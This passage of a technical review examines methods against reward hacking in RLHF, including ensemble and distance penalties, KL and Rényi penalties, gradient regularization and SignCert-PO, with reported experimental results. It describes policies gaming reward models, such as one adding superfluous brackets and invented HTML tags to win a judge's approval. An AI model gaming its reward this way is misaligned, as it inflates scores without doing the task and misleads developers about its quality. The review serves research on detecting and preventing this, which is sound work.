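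The lists are especially worrying because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a developer who compared how often each feature appeared in the two groups would have had no warning. Coste and colleagues may have found more optimistic results partly because they flipped labels at random, which gives the models no consistent bias to learn in common. Real annotators have many consistent biases.

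Another objection to ensembles is that they take extra memory and computation, even when the members share most of their weights, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Most developers cannot pretrain five large models just to get varied errors.

### Distance from ordinary responses

A distance penalty needs only one reward model. It measures how unusual a response is, whether or not several models would agree about it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Miao, Ding and colleagues built such a penalty on a reward model called InfoRM, which squeezes each response through an information bottleneck. The network turns a response into a short latent vector with some random noise added, and computes the score from that vector alone. Its loss is

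Bradley-Terry loss + β · KL(latent distribution for this response ‖ standard normal distribution)

The second term is zero only if every response has the same latent distribution, in which case the vector contains no information about the response. Any such information adds to the loss, so training tends to keep only what helps predict people's choices.

Miao and colleagues then had each starting policy answer a set of prompts, and computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the latent vectors. During PPO, they subtracted from the reward a multiple γ of the Mahalanobis distance of each new response's latent vector s:

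reward = r − γ · √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the center, scaling each direction by its standard deviation. Suppose ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A response 2 units from the center in the first direction has a distance of 1, while a response 1 unit away in the second has a distance of 10. Euclidean distance would rank the second response as closer. In the experiments, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from normal ones, but Euclidean distance didn't.

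Miao and colleagues show that the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning in the latent space. For example, if the reward head is linear and its weights are uncertain, with covariance matrix C, then the standard deviation of a response's score is √(sᵀCs), which has the same form as the distance. C is small in directions where the training data vary a lot, because the data determine the weights well there. Subtracting a multiple of the distance is therefore much like subtracting a multiple of the score's standard deviation.

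They tested the method with PPO on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. For Llama 2 7B, the policy trained with InfoRM alone beat the one trained with an ordinary reward model on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13.9%. Adding the distance penalty helped little on these prompts, with 28.2% wins and 24.2% losses against InfoRM alone. It helped more on harmlessness prompts, with 39.2% wins and 16.3% losses. The other three models also gained more on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone had begun to deteriorate late in training. On both kinds of prompt, InfoRM with the penalty also clearly beat an ensemble of reward models that used the lowest score.

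This is the best evidence for a distance penalty in actual policy training. However, the penalty measures distance from the center of the starting policy's responses, rather than from the comparisons that trained the reward model. If those responses are already outside the reward model's training data, the penalty can't detect it. The penalty may also discourage improvement when a policy becomes much better than its starting point, as a KL penalty may. Unlike a KL penalty, it ignores changes in wording that don't change the latent vector.

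The method also depends on the bottleneck. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, so developers can't just add the distance penalty to an existing reward model. But the bottleneck could discard the features that distinguish an exploit from a good answer. The two would then have similar latent vectors, and the exploit would get a high score with no penalty.

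The distance can also be used to detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues flagged responses beyond a distance that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should exceed, and the flagged share rose sharply as reward hacking set in. A developer could stop training at that point. But the flagged share is less informative when the policy has been trained to keep the same distance small.

### How much to deduct

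None of the four 2026 works on reward uncertainty discussed from here on reports policy-gradient training with a penalized reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, is purely theoretical, and derives how large the deduction should be. The paper treats the reward of a response as a probability distribution p and imagines an adversary who can replace it with a worse one, at a price of β for each unit of KL divergence from p. The average reward that remains, including the price, is the effective reward:

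effective reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

This is a soft minimum over the rewards that p allows. As β grows, it approaches the mean, and as β shrinks toward zero, it approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

μ − σ² / (2β)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Suppose an unfamiliar response has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, while a familiar one has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 0.5, the effective rewards are 2.00 and 2.46, so the familiar response wins. With β = 5, they are 2.90 and about 2.50, and the unfamiliar one wins.

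Hahami and colleagues propose using the coefficient of the KL penalty as β, so that developers have one fewer setting to choose. This gives extreme values of λ. The PPO runs by Coste and colleagues included λ = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01. With that KL coefficient, the formula would set λ at 50, and even a standard deviation of 0.2 would lower a response's score by 2 points. Hahami and colleagues also allow for a separate coefficient, but developers would then have to choose the extra setting after all.

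The normal approximation can also be far too low for a small ensemble. For response B in the table, with β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 1.54 and the approximation gives 0.33, even though no model scored B below 1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because so few scores are weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

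The same paper also derives the opposite rule, under which uncertainty makes a response more attractive. Averaging e^(r/β) over p, as a standard Bayesian treatment of the KL-penalized objective does, gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β) when p is normal. Pessimism therefore requires, in addition to uncertainty, the premise that p may be too favorable, which is plausible for responses that an optimizer has selected for their high scores.

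### Uncertainty estimates on fixed data

A penalty can only be as good as the uncertainty estimate it uses. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate uncertainty: an ensemble of small heads on a shared network, an ensemble of lightweight adapters that modify the whole network, random dropout in a DPO-trained model, and a single linear head with a probability distribution over its weights. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets. The main measure, computed on RewardBench, gives higher scores to models with high confidence in their correct predictions and low confidence in their wrong ones.

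The probabilistic linear head, which computes uncertainty much as the Mahalanobis penalty computes distance, did best in most settings but not on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network frozen improved a great deal when they started from an existing reward model rather than a general language model. Larger models gave diminishing returns, apparently because they were more overconfident.

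*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to keep the optimizer's effects separate from the quality of the estimates. This makes the comparison cleaner, but RewardBench contains ordinary responses, and a penalty has to work on responses that a policy has found by maximizing the score. Results on the two kinds of response can differ a lot. In the Adv-RM experiments, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary responses but strongly related to it on the attacker's responses.

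Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed their method for GRPO. Their reward model predicts a range for the reward, and a procedure called conformal prediction adjusts the ranges until they cover a chosen share of held-out examples, here 90%. During policy training, the width of the range gives a noise variance for each response. The method subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores, and calls the rest the signal variance. Each advantage then becomes

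signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response) · (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

In one example, a user wants a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a long and repetitive one scores 20, and the mean of the group of four is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. If the noise variance is 80 for the long answer and 4 for each of the others, reweighting lowers the long answer's advantage to 0.50. But the good answer's advantage is now −0.18, because the long answer's inflated score still counts fully toward the group mean. Reweighting can shrink an advantage but can't change its sign, so the policy still learns to write more like the long answer and less like the good one. Subtracting a penalty from the scores before computing the mean could put the good answer ahead of the long one.

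Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their results are predictions on fixed test sets. On the half of each test set where the method was most confident, it explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in ratings on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. They leave broader tests in policy training to future work and acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable if the policy's responses shift too far. The coverage guarantee holds only for responses from the same distribution as the held-out examples, and reward hacking moves the policy away from that distribution.

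### Errors that all the models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what an ensemble can and can't detect. They write each model's score as the true quality plus an error. If there are J models, whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

average disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1) / J

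Disagreement reflects only the part of the errors that averaging reduces. As ρ approaches 1, disagreement vanishes and the mean has as much error as a single model. At ρ = 0.5, averaging four models is equivalent to averaging 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much quality best-of-n selection can lose by relying on the mean. At ρ = 0.5, going from four models to infinitely many would lower their bound by only about 11%.

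In measurements of real reward models from three families, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the standard of quality was another learned model, and any noise in that standard looks like an error shared by all the models being measured. Two such standards from different families had a rank correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

A firmer test used grade-school math problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and an ensemble of five reward models was used to select one. Selecting by the plain mean gave a correct answer for 12 problems, while the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each gave 13. The best single model, chosen beforehand on other problems, gave 9. No other rule differed from the mean by a statistically reliable amount. But the language model solved only 3% of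 problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage. A pilot that used disagreement to choose training pairs for DPO was also too small to be conclusive.

Their most general result holds regardless of these measurements. If a response's true quality is lower by some amount and every model's error is higher by the same amount, the scores stay the same. Scores of 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 could therefore come from an excellent response or from a worthless one that all three models overrate. No rule for combining the scores, even a well-tuned one, can distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks the answer or a new human judgment.

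## The case for restraining the policy update instead

A reward model's errors do harm only if training leads the policy to behavior that the model scores wrongly. Hidden-state regularization and adversarial negatives try to repair the reward model, and uncertainty penalties discount its scores. Developers could instead leave the model and its scores unchanged and restrain the policy's updates so that it stays where the scores are accurate. This requires no new comparisons and no second reward model.

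### What a KL penalty can and can't do

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which assumes that the reward model can judge the kind of response the reference model would write. In the original gold-reward experiment, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under PPO depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty coefficient. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as ending the run sooner. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they left it out of their other runs.

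Stopping early still helps when nobody can see the gold score. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, policies trained with PPO against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge", because it only shrinks the region in which the policy maximizes a wrong score.

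The penalty can also hold back real improvement. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training against an imperfect checker was already suppressing reward hacking. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the base model's mixture of correct answers and hacks, so it helps only if training would otherwise reach a worse mixture.

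### Rare responses with extreme scores

Because KL divergence averages over the policy's own responses, a policy can make a very rare response millions of times more common while barely increasing the divergence, as long as the response stays rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the consequences when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

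Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference model. A policy could raise it to 10/t and otherwise write as before. This would add at least 10 to the average reward. With t = 1,000, the policy gives extreme responses 1% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 responses and the divergence is only 0.0003. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy has a much higher reward but is no better than before, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This fails when the tail is light. If the reference probability is e^(−t), the same policy change gives a divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

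Existing reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models on random tokens and on a chat model's responses, and the distributions looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in reward, at a KL divergence of about 13.

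For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues derived the opposite result, in which relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. But the gold scores of Gao and colleagues fell, which Kwa and colleagues think happened because errors depend on quality. In their example, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a variance of 4, only on responses whose quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to responses in that range. Average quality then approaches 1 (not 0, as they say), which is still below the quality of the best responses. So the theorem against KL penalties probably doesn't describe today's reward hacking, and the theorem in their favor assumes that errors are independent of quality, which seems to be false.

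If heavy tails did occur, a different divergence would help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α, with α above 1:

log(average of (π / π_ref)^α under π_ref) / (α − 1)

The power makes the penalty large when the policy makes a rare response much more likely. In the example with t = 1,000,000, the divergence of order 2 is 18.4, while the KL divergence is 0.0003. They tested the idea with GRPO on a 1.5B policy, after raising the proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to create heavy tails artificially. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it typically rose and leveled off. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier found that the chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, often gave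 a higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to its coefficient.

### Penalizing the policy gradient

Distance from a reference model is only a stand-in for what developers care about, the reward model's accuracy on the responses that the policy now writes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from an objective that includes this accuracy directly:

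average reward − γ · Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses

Computing the second term would take fresh comparisons at every step. They replace it with the squared length of the policy gradient:

J(θ) − γ · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

Here J is the average reward and θ is the policy's weights. The gradient penalties used in control act on the slope of the reward with respect to its input. This penalty acts on the slope of J with respect to the weights, which are continuous even though text is not.

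The penalty favors flat peaks over sharp ones. The gradient and the penalty are both zero at the top of a peak, but random sampling keeps the policy slightly off the top. At a distance d from the top of a peak with curvature c, the gradient is c · d and the penalty is γc²d². At the same distance, ten times the curvature gives a hundred times the penalty.

Following this penalty means knowing how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. A finite-difference estimate of that change needs only two ordinary gradients:

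1. Sample responses and compute g, the gradient of the training loss (the loss is −J).
2. Shift the weights to θ + εg, with ε = 0.001, and compute the gradient g′ on the same responses.
3. Restore the weights and update them with g + γ · (g′ − g)/ε.

If the slope barely changes over the small shift, g′ is close to g and the update is nearly the ordinary one. Strictly, the shifted policy should generate its own responses, but Ackermann and colleagues found that reusing the old ones worked, so the method adds little computing time. In their math experiments, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

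### From flat optima to accurate rewards

A low gradient norm is useful only if it coincides with an accurate reward model. The argument for this has three steps. First, the penalty leads to flat optima, where small shifts in the weights reduce the average reward by at most some amount F.

The second step goes from weights to actions. It assumes a policy that draws continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution around a mean, so that shifting the weights moves the mean. Let D be the distance that these shifts can move it in any direction, M a limit on how fast the proxy's slope can change, and n the average size of the Gaussian noise. The slope of the proxy reward at the mean action is then at most

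F/D + M · D/2 + M · n

A gentle slope makes "sharp pairs" rare. These are pairs of actions within distance δ of each other whose proxy rewards differ by more than K.

The third step assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L. Two actions within δ of each other then differ by at most Lδ in true quality, so if Lδ is small, people would choose between them almost at random. A proxy that is confident about such a pair must be wrong, and its Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at least

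2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · probability of a sharp pair

With K = 4, Lδ = 0.5 and sharp pairs making up 10% of all pairs, the excess is at least 0.026.

By this inequality, sharp pairs imply errors, but a reward with no sharp pairs can still be wrong everywhere. The second step also has a gap, because the bound on the slope requires a lower limit for D and the paper gives only an upper one.

The harder problem is that language models don't draw actions from a Gaussian, and a Lipschitz true reward requires a distance between texts under which quality changes gradually. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance between hidden states, but they admit that in math, arguably only one answer deserves any reward. Their theory therefore relies on the same smoothness found in control tasks, although it penalizes the policy update rather than the reward model. For text, support for this approach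 has to come from the experiments instead of the theory.

### Resetting the reference

The first experiments used an indirect form of the method, reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. The gradient norm jumps after each reset and falls once the reward has leveled off. In a run with Pythia 1B, a small open model, random changes to the weights reduced the reward less as the gradient norm fell. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses, as labeled by a gold model, fell too. This is a correlation within training runs, but the theory predicts it.

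The task was TL;DR, in which the policy summarizes Reddit posts. The gold model rated the 1B policy's summaries better than the reference summaries 62.2% of the time after GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. Resets also raised this rate from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed at about 82%.

Resets worked better than weakening the penalty, although the two are equivalent in the exact solution. There, one round multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), so i rounds multiply it by e^(ir/β), as would a single round with a coefficient of β/i. In practice, no fixed coefficient matched the resets, and a coefficient that shrank on the same schedule closed only part of the gap. The result evidently depends on the path the policy takes during training as well as on the theoretical optimum. Flatness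 is one possible reason. A simpler one, which Ackermann and colleagues also mention, is that each new reference keeps the policy close to the good region it has just found.

### Results with the explicit penalty

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference responses to general instructions. The GSM8K figures are true accuracy on math problems after training on scores from either a 1.5B language model acting as judge or a program that checks the answer.

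| Training | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 1.5B, language model judge | GSM8K, 1.5B, program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Reference resets | 49.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The judge was given the correct answer and still gave high scores to wrong ones. In a similar run with a 0.5B policy, the unregularized policy learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. A program is harder to exploit, but it also gave points for formatting, and the unregularized 0.5B policy gained those points at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularization slightly lowered the formatting score and raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%.

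These effects are large, but the comparison with KL is less even than it looks. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty, so a better KL coefficient might have narrowed the gap. They tuned both on AlpacaFarm, but GPT-4.1 Nano provided the comparisons that trained the reward model and judged the final policies, so the test can't reveal errors in GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. When they repeated the 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment with three reward models, gradient regularization helped most with the weaker ones, and resets did slightly better with the strongest.

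### Flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization may favor flat but incorrect maxima. If a reward has such maxima, the penalty could cause reward hacking, and a developer watching the gradient norm would be falsely reassured. The researchers didn't see this happen and know of no reward with this property. But the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested accepted many different non-answers, from a colon to stock opening phrases, which suggests that the error covers a broad region rather than a narrow peak.

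A small gradient can also mean that the policy has stopped exploring. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and so is the gradient. *SAGE* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL penalty had higher training rewards than the versions with one, and smaller gradient norms throughout training, but much worse final results. A developer therefore can't judge from the gradient norm alone whether the reward is accurate.

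Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit for checkers that accept or reject each response. Suppose a checker accepts two kinds of response, one correct and the other a hack. A good method would make the hacks rarer without making the correct responses rarer. If the labels are swapped, so that the first kind is the hack, the checker's scores, the gradients and everything else recorded during training stay the same. A method that relies only on that information will therefore do the same thing in both cases and fail in at least one. This applies to both KL penalties and gradient regularization. They may still work in practice, because hacks may usually sit on sharper peaks than good responses do. Testing that assumption requires some labels from outside training, which Moya and colleagues get by auditing a sample of accepted responses.

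### Doubting one response at a time

A KL or gradient penalty applies to the policy as a whole. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) present SignCert-PO, which adjusts the update separately for each response. It measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, which would reverse that response's update.

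With a linear head, the reward is the product w · h of the head's weights and the hidden state, plus a constant. If h̄ is the average hidden state of the responses to the same prompt, the advantage of response j is

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

Changing w by a vector of length ε can change this by at most ε · ‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

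SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case over all changes of length up to ε:

worst-case advantage = (1 − ε/Δ_j) · A_j

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, but the first one's hidden state is 4 units from the average and the second one's is 20. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 1.2 and the second becomes −2, so the policy learns to avoid the second response. Hong and colleagues worried about responses like the second, whose high scores come from long hidden states.

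Ono and colleagues set ε in each batch so that a chosen share of responses falls below it, and they let the multiplier go negative for those responses. In one set of runs the share was 0.4, so the method reversed the update for 40% of the responses, which is a much stronger intervention than "reweighting" suggests.

The derivation considers changes only to the reward model's head, but Δ also predicted which advantages would keep their sign under small random changes to the whole model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Δ can't detect a bias that was consistent across the training comparisons. If the head strongly rewards length, a long response's advantage will stay positive under small changes, even if it is positive only because the response is long.

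The table compares win rates, judged by a gold model, for several competing methods. They include the ensemble penalty of Coste and colleagues and the support-based method of Dai and colleagues. AdvPO is a pessimistic method that estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model.

| Training | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
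| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Support-based method | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO also came first on TL;DR with two larger policies, by smaller margins. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, where the support-based method won by 12 points and SignCert-PO did no better than plain GRPO. On AlpacaFarm, plain GRPO left both policies worse than before training, and SignCert-PO prevented this. It added almost no running time and helped most when the reward model was trained on few comparisons.

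SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. With Pythia 1B and a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than GRPO, but Ono and colleagues don't report that comparison at higher coefficients. Ackermann and colleagues, using the same task, policy model and gold model, tried coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 and reached 62.2% with ordinary GRPO. The two setups may differ in other ways, such as the amount of preference data, but a stronger KL penalty might have closed most of the gap between GRPO and SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, and a developer wouldn't have a gold model.

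### When earlier caution seems to backfire

A developer can also restrain the policy before reinforcement learning begins. In DPO, the coefficient β sets how strongly the policy stays near its reference model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that starts closer to familiar text exploits a reward model more, although one would expect it to do so less.

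They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general chat comparisons at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version online on GSM8K problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three 1.7B reward models trained on the same chat data, and true performance was accuracy, the share of correct answers. To measure damage, they divided the proxy reward and accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and summed the positive differences over training. Damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

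Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β concentrates the policy on a narrow range of responses, that the reward models disagree more about these responses, and that training exploits the disagreement. Average disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the policies' entropy, which measures how varied their output is, was nearly the same in all three cases, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative policy's responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than the others' were. Sahoo and colleagues give a proof in their appendix to support the link between β and entropy, but it concludes that entropy never falls as β rises, while their explanation requires it to fall.

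The main result is also fragile. It rests on three numbers being in increasing order, which would happen by chance one time in six. The online KL coefficient was also proportional to β, so the experiment can't separate the effects of earlier and later caution. The difference between the two rewards was negative for most of training, reaching −3 million in the run with the lowest β. A starting accuracy of zero would explain that figure, because the formula then divides by a tiny constant. In that case, a single correct answer would cancel any hacking measured at that step, and the least conservative policy would look the safest.

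Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs more values of β and more models. The possibility they raise is still worth testing, because a policy can stay close to its reference model while answering questions that its reward model was not trained to score. A better test would vary β in the DPO stage, hold the online coefficient fixed, and report accuracy without dividing it by its starting value.

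## Whether a reward over text can be made smooth

Gradient penalties, the best-known way to smooth a reward in control, are hard to find in work on reward models for text. One obstacle lies in the definition of smoothness. A reward r has a Lipschitz constant K if every pair of inputs satisfies

|r(y₁) − r(y₂)| ≤ K · d(y₁, y₂)

where d is the distance between the two inputs. Control tasks usually come with a natural d, but for text somebody has to choose one under which quality changes gradually.

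### What counts as a small change

Suppose a prompt asks whether death cap mushrooms are safe to eat, and there are three responses:

- A: Death caps are not safe to eat.
- B: Death caps are safe to eat.
- C: Nobody should ever consume this poisonous mushroom.

A good reward should give A and C about the same score and B a much lower one. But edit distance, the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, ranks B as more similar to A than C is, because B is one edit away from A and C is seven.

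If the right scores are 3 for A and C and −3 for B, K has to be at least 6 per edit. But with K = 6, two responses seven edits apart can differ by 42, so the constraint rules out almost nothing. With K = 0.5, the scores of A and B can differ by at most 0.5, so the reward model would assign a probability of at most 0.62 to the safe answer being preferred. The constraint doesn't help with A and C either, because it allows equal scores but doesn't require them.

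*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), a paper on control, makes the general point that one constant can't suit every region of the input space. A local constant, which can vary by region, is less restrictive but doesn't solve the problem here, because any region around A that contains anything else is likely to contain B.

Another option is the distance between embeddings, vectors that a network computes to represent whole texts. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists, for each of four machine-written sentences, the three most similar training sentences by embedding and the three most similar by shared three-word sequences. The two lists never had a sentence in common. For a garbled machine-written sentence about Trump, Pence and Florida, the closest match by embedding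 was a fluent sentence about Trump leading the polls, with a similarity of 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. A reward for good writing should score those two sentences very differently, so embedding distance can fail in the same way as edit distance.

A distance based on meaning would put A close to C and far from B. But measuring it requires a model that understands both texts, and that model makes its own errors outside its training data. Texts that are close in meaning can also differ in quality. By most measures, two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point have nearly the same meaning, but one of them could be dangerous.

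One could also fit the distance to the scores. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) does this for a different problem, the search for designs with high measured scores. Its Lipschitz loss reshapes the embeddings so that the distance between two designs tracks the difference between their scores. In a reward model, such a distance would be learned from the same comparisons as the reward, so it would add no independent information about unfamiliar text.

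Theoretical work often assumes that a reward is smooth without needing a good distance between texts. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) treats a language model's output as an array of logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, and assumes that the reward is Lipschitz with respect to them. The paper justifies this by noting that standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. That is also true of a network whose reward drops by 6 when "not" disappears. The size of the constant matters for reward hacking, and this argument doesn't bound it.

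*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) slightly perturbed the embeddings of 100 prompts from math, coding and science tests and found that the value of the model's continuation barely changed. However, that value was the model's own log-likelihood, which is probably smoother than a judgment of correctness. The paper warns that the smoothness assumption may fail for discontinuous rewards.

### Gradient penalties on text from 2017 to 2019

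Before RLHF became common, researchers tried to smooth a learned score for text using generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator, as adversarial imitation learning does, but the generator produces images or text instead of behavior.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) proposed the gradient penalty to replace weight clipping, which forces every weight into a small range and had pushed the discriminator toward overly simple functions. Most of the experiments used images, but in one the generator wrote strings of 32 characters. At each position it output a probability for every character rather than choosing one, and the discriminator took these probabilities as input. The discriminator received real text as one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the actual character and a 0 for all the others. The penalty applied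 at blends of real and generated strings, and the generator learned by following the discriminator's slope, much as the control policies followed the slope of their critic.

This input format also determines the distance between strings. One-hot vectors for any two different characters are √2 apart, so two strings that differ in n positions are √(2n) apart. A discriminator with a slope of at most 1 can therefore change its score by at most √2 (about 1.41) when one character changes, whether the change is a harmless typo or a wrong digit. In effect, the method smoothed the discriminator with respect to a kind of edit distance.

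When the discriminator receives continuous output from the generator instead of discrete words, it can easily tell that output from real text. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) illustrates this with a language of two words, where real text can only be one of two points but the generator's output can lie anywhere on the line between them. The discriminator can separate the two without learning anything about language, and the generator may then get almost no useful gradient. *TextKD-GAN* (2019) criticizes this whole family of methods for the same reason. A reward model in RLHF doesn't have this problem because the policy gives it discrete tokens.

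*Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Lee, 2018) came closer to the RLHF setting. Its generator learned to summarize articles without article-summary pairs. The generator earned reward if a second network could reconstruct the article from the summary, and if a discriminator classified the summary as human-written. In one version, the discriminator received probabilities, as in the work of Gulrajani and colleagues. In the other, the discriminator received the sampled words, and the generator learned by REINFORCE, with each word rewarded by how much it changed the discriminator's score. Both discriminators had a gradient penalty.

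On English news, both versions raised the summaries' word overlap with human-written headlines (ROUGE-1) from 21.3 before adversarial training to 28.1. On Chinese news, it rose from 28.4 to 38.2 with probabilities and 41.3 with REINFORCE. So a gradient penalty can be part of a system that trains a text generator by policy gradient, but it is less clear whether the penalty helped. Wang and Lee report that it worked better than weight clipping, but they describe no run without either constraint. Their discriminator also kept training alongside the generator.

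ScratchGAN, built by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, used REINFORCE without a gradient penalty. Earlier text GANs were first trained as ordinary language models, with only a little adversarial training afterwards. ScratchGAN started from random weights, and its discriminator scored every word as the sentence grew. Regularizing the discriminator with dropout, weight decay and layer normalization, which rescales the activity within each layer, improved results substantially, although larger batches helped more. The researchers suggest that regularization helps because a discriminator that hasn't memorized its training data gives the generator a smoother signal. Orsini and colleagues later found that dropout and weight decay did about as well as a gradient penalty in control tasks.

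Two more direct attempts to make the problem continuous failed. The ScratchGAN researchers tried the Wasserstein loss that Gulrajani and colleagues had used, with an approximate gradient through the discrete words, and they tried a generator that produced word embeddings directly. The networks were small and wrote single, often garbled sentences, so these failures don't rule out smoothing a modern reward model. But the experiments do show that general regularizers could help a learned text reward under policy gradient without anyone defining a distance.

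### Smoothing compared with discrete edits

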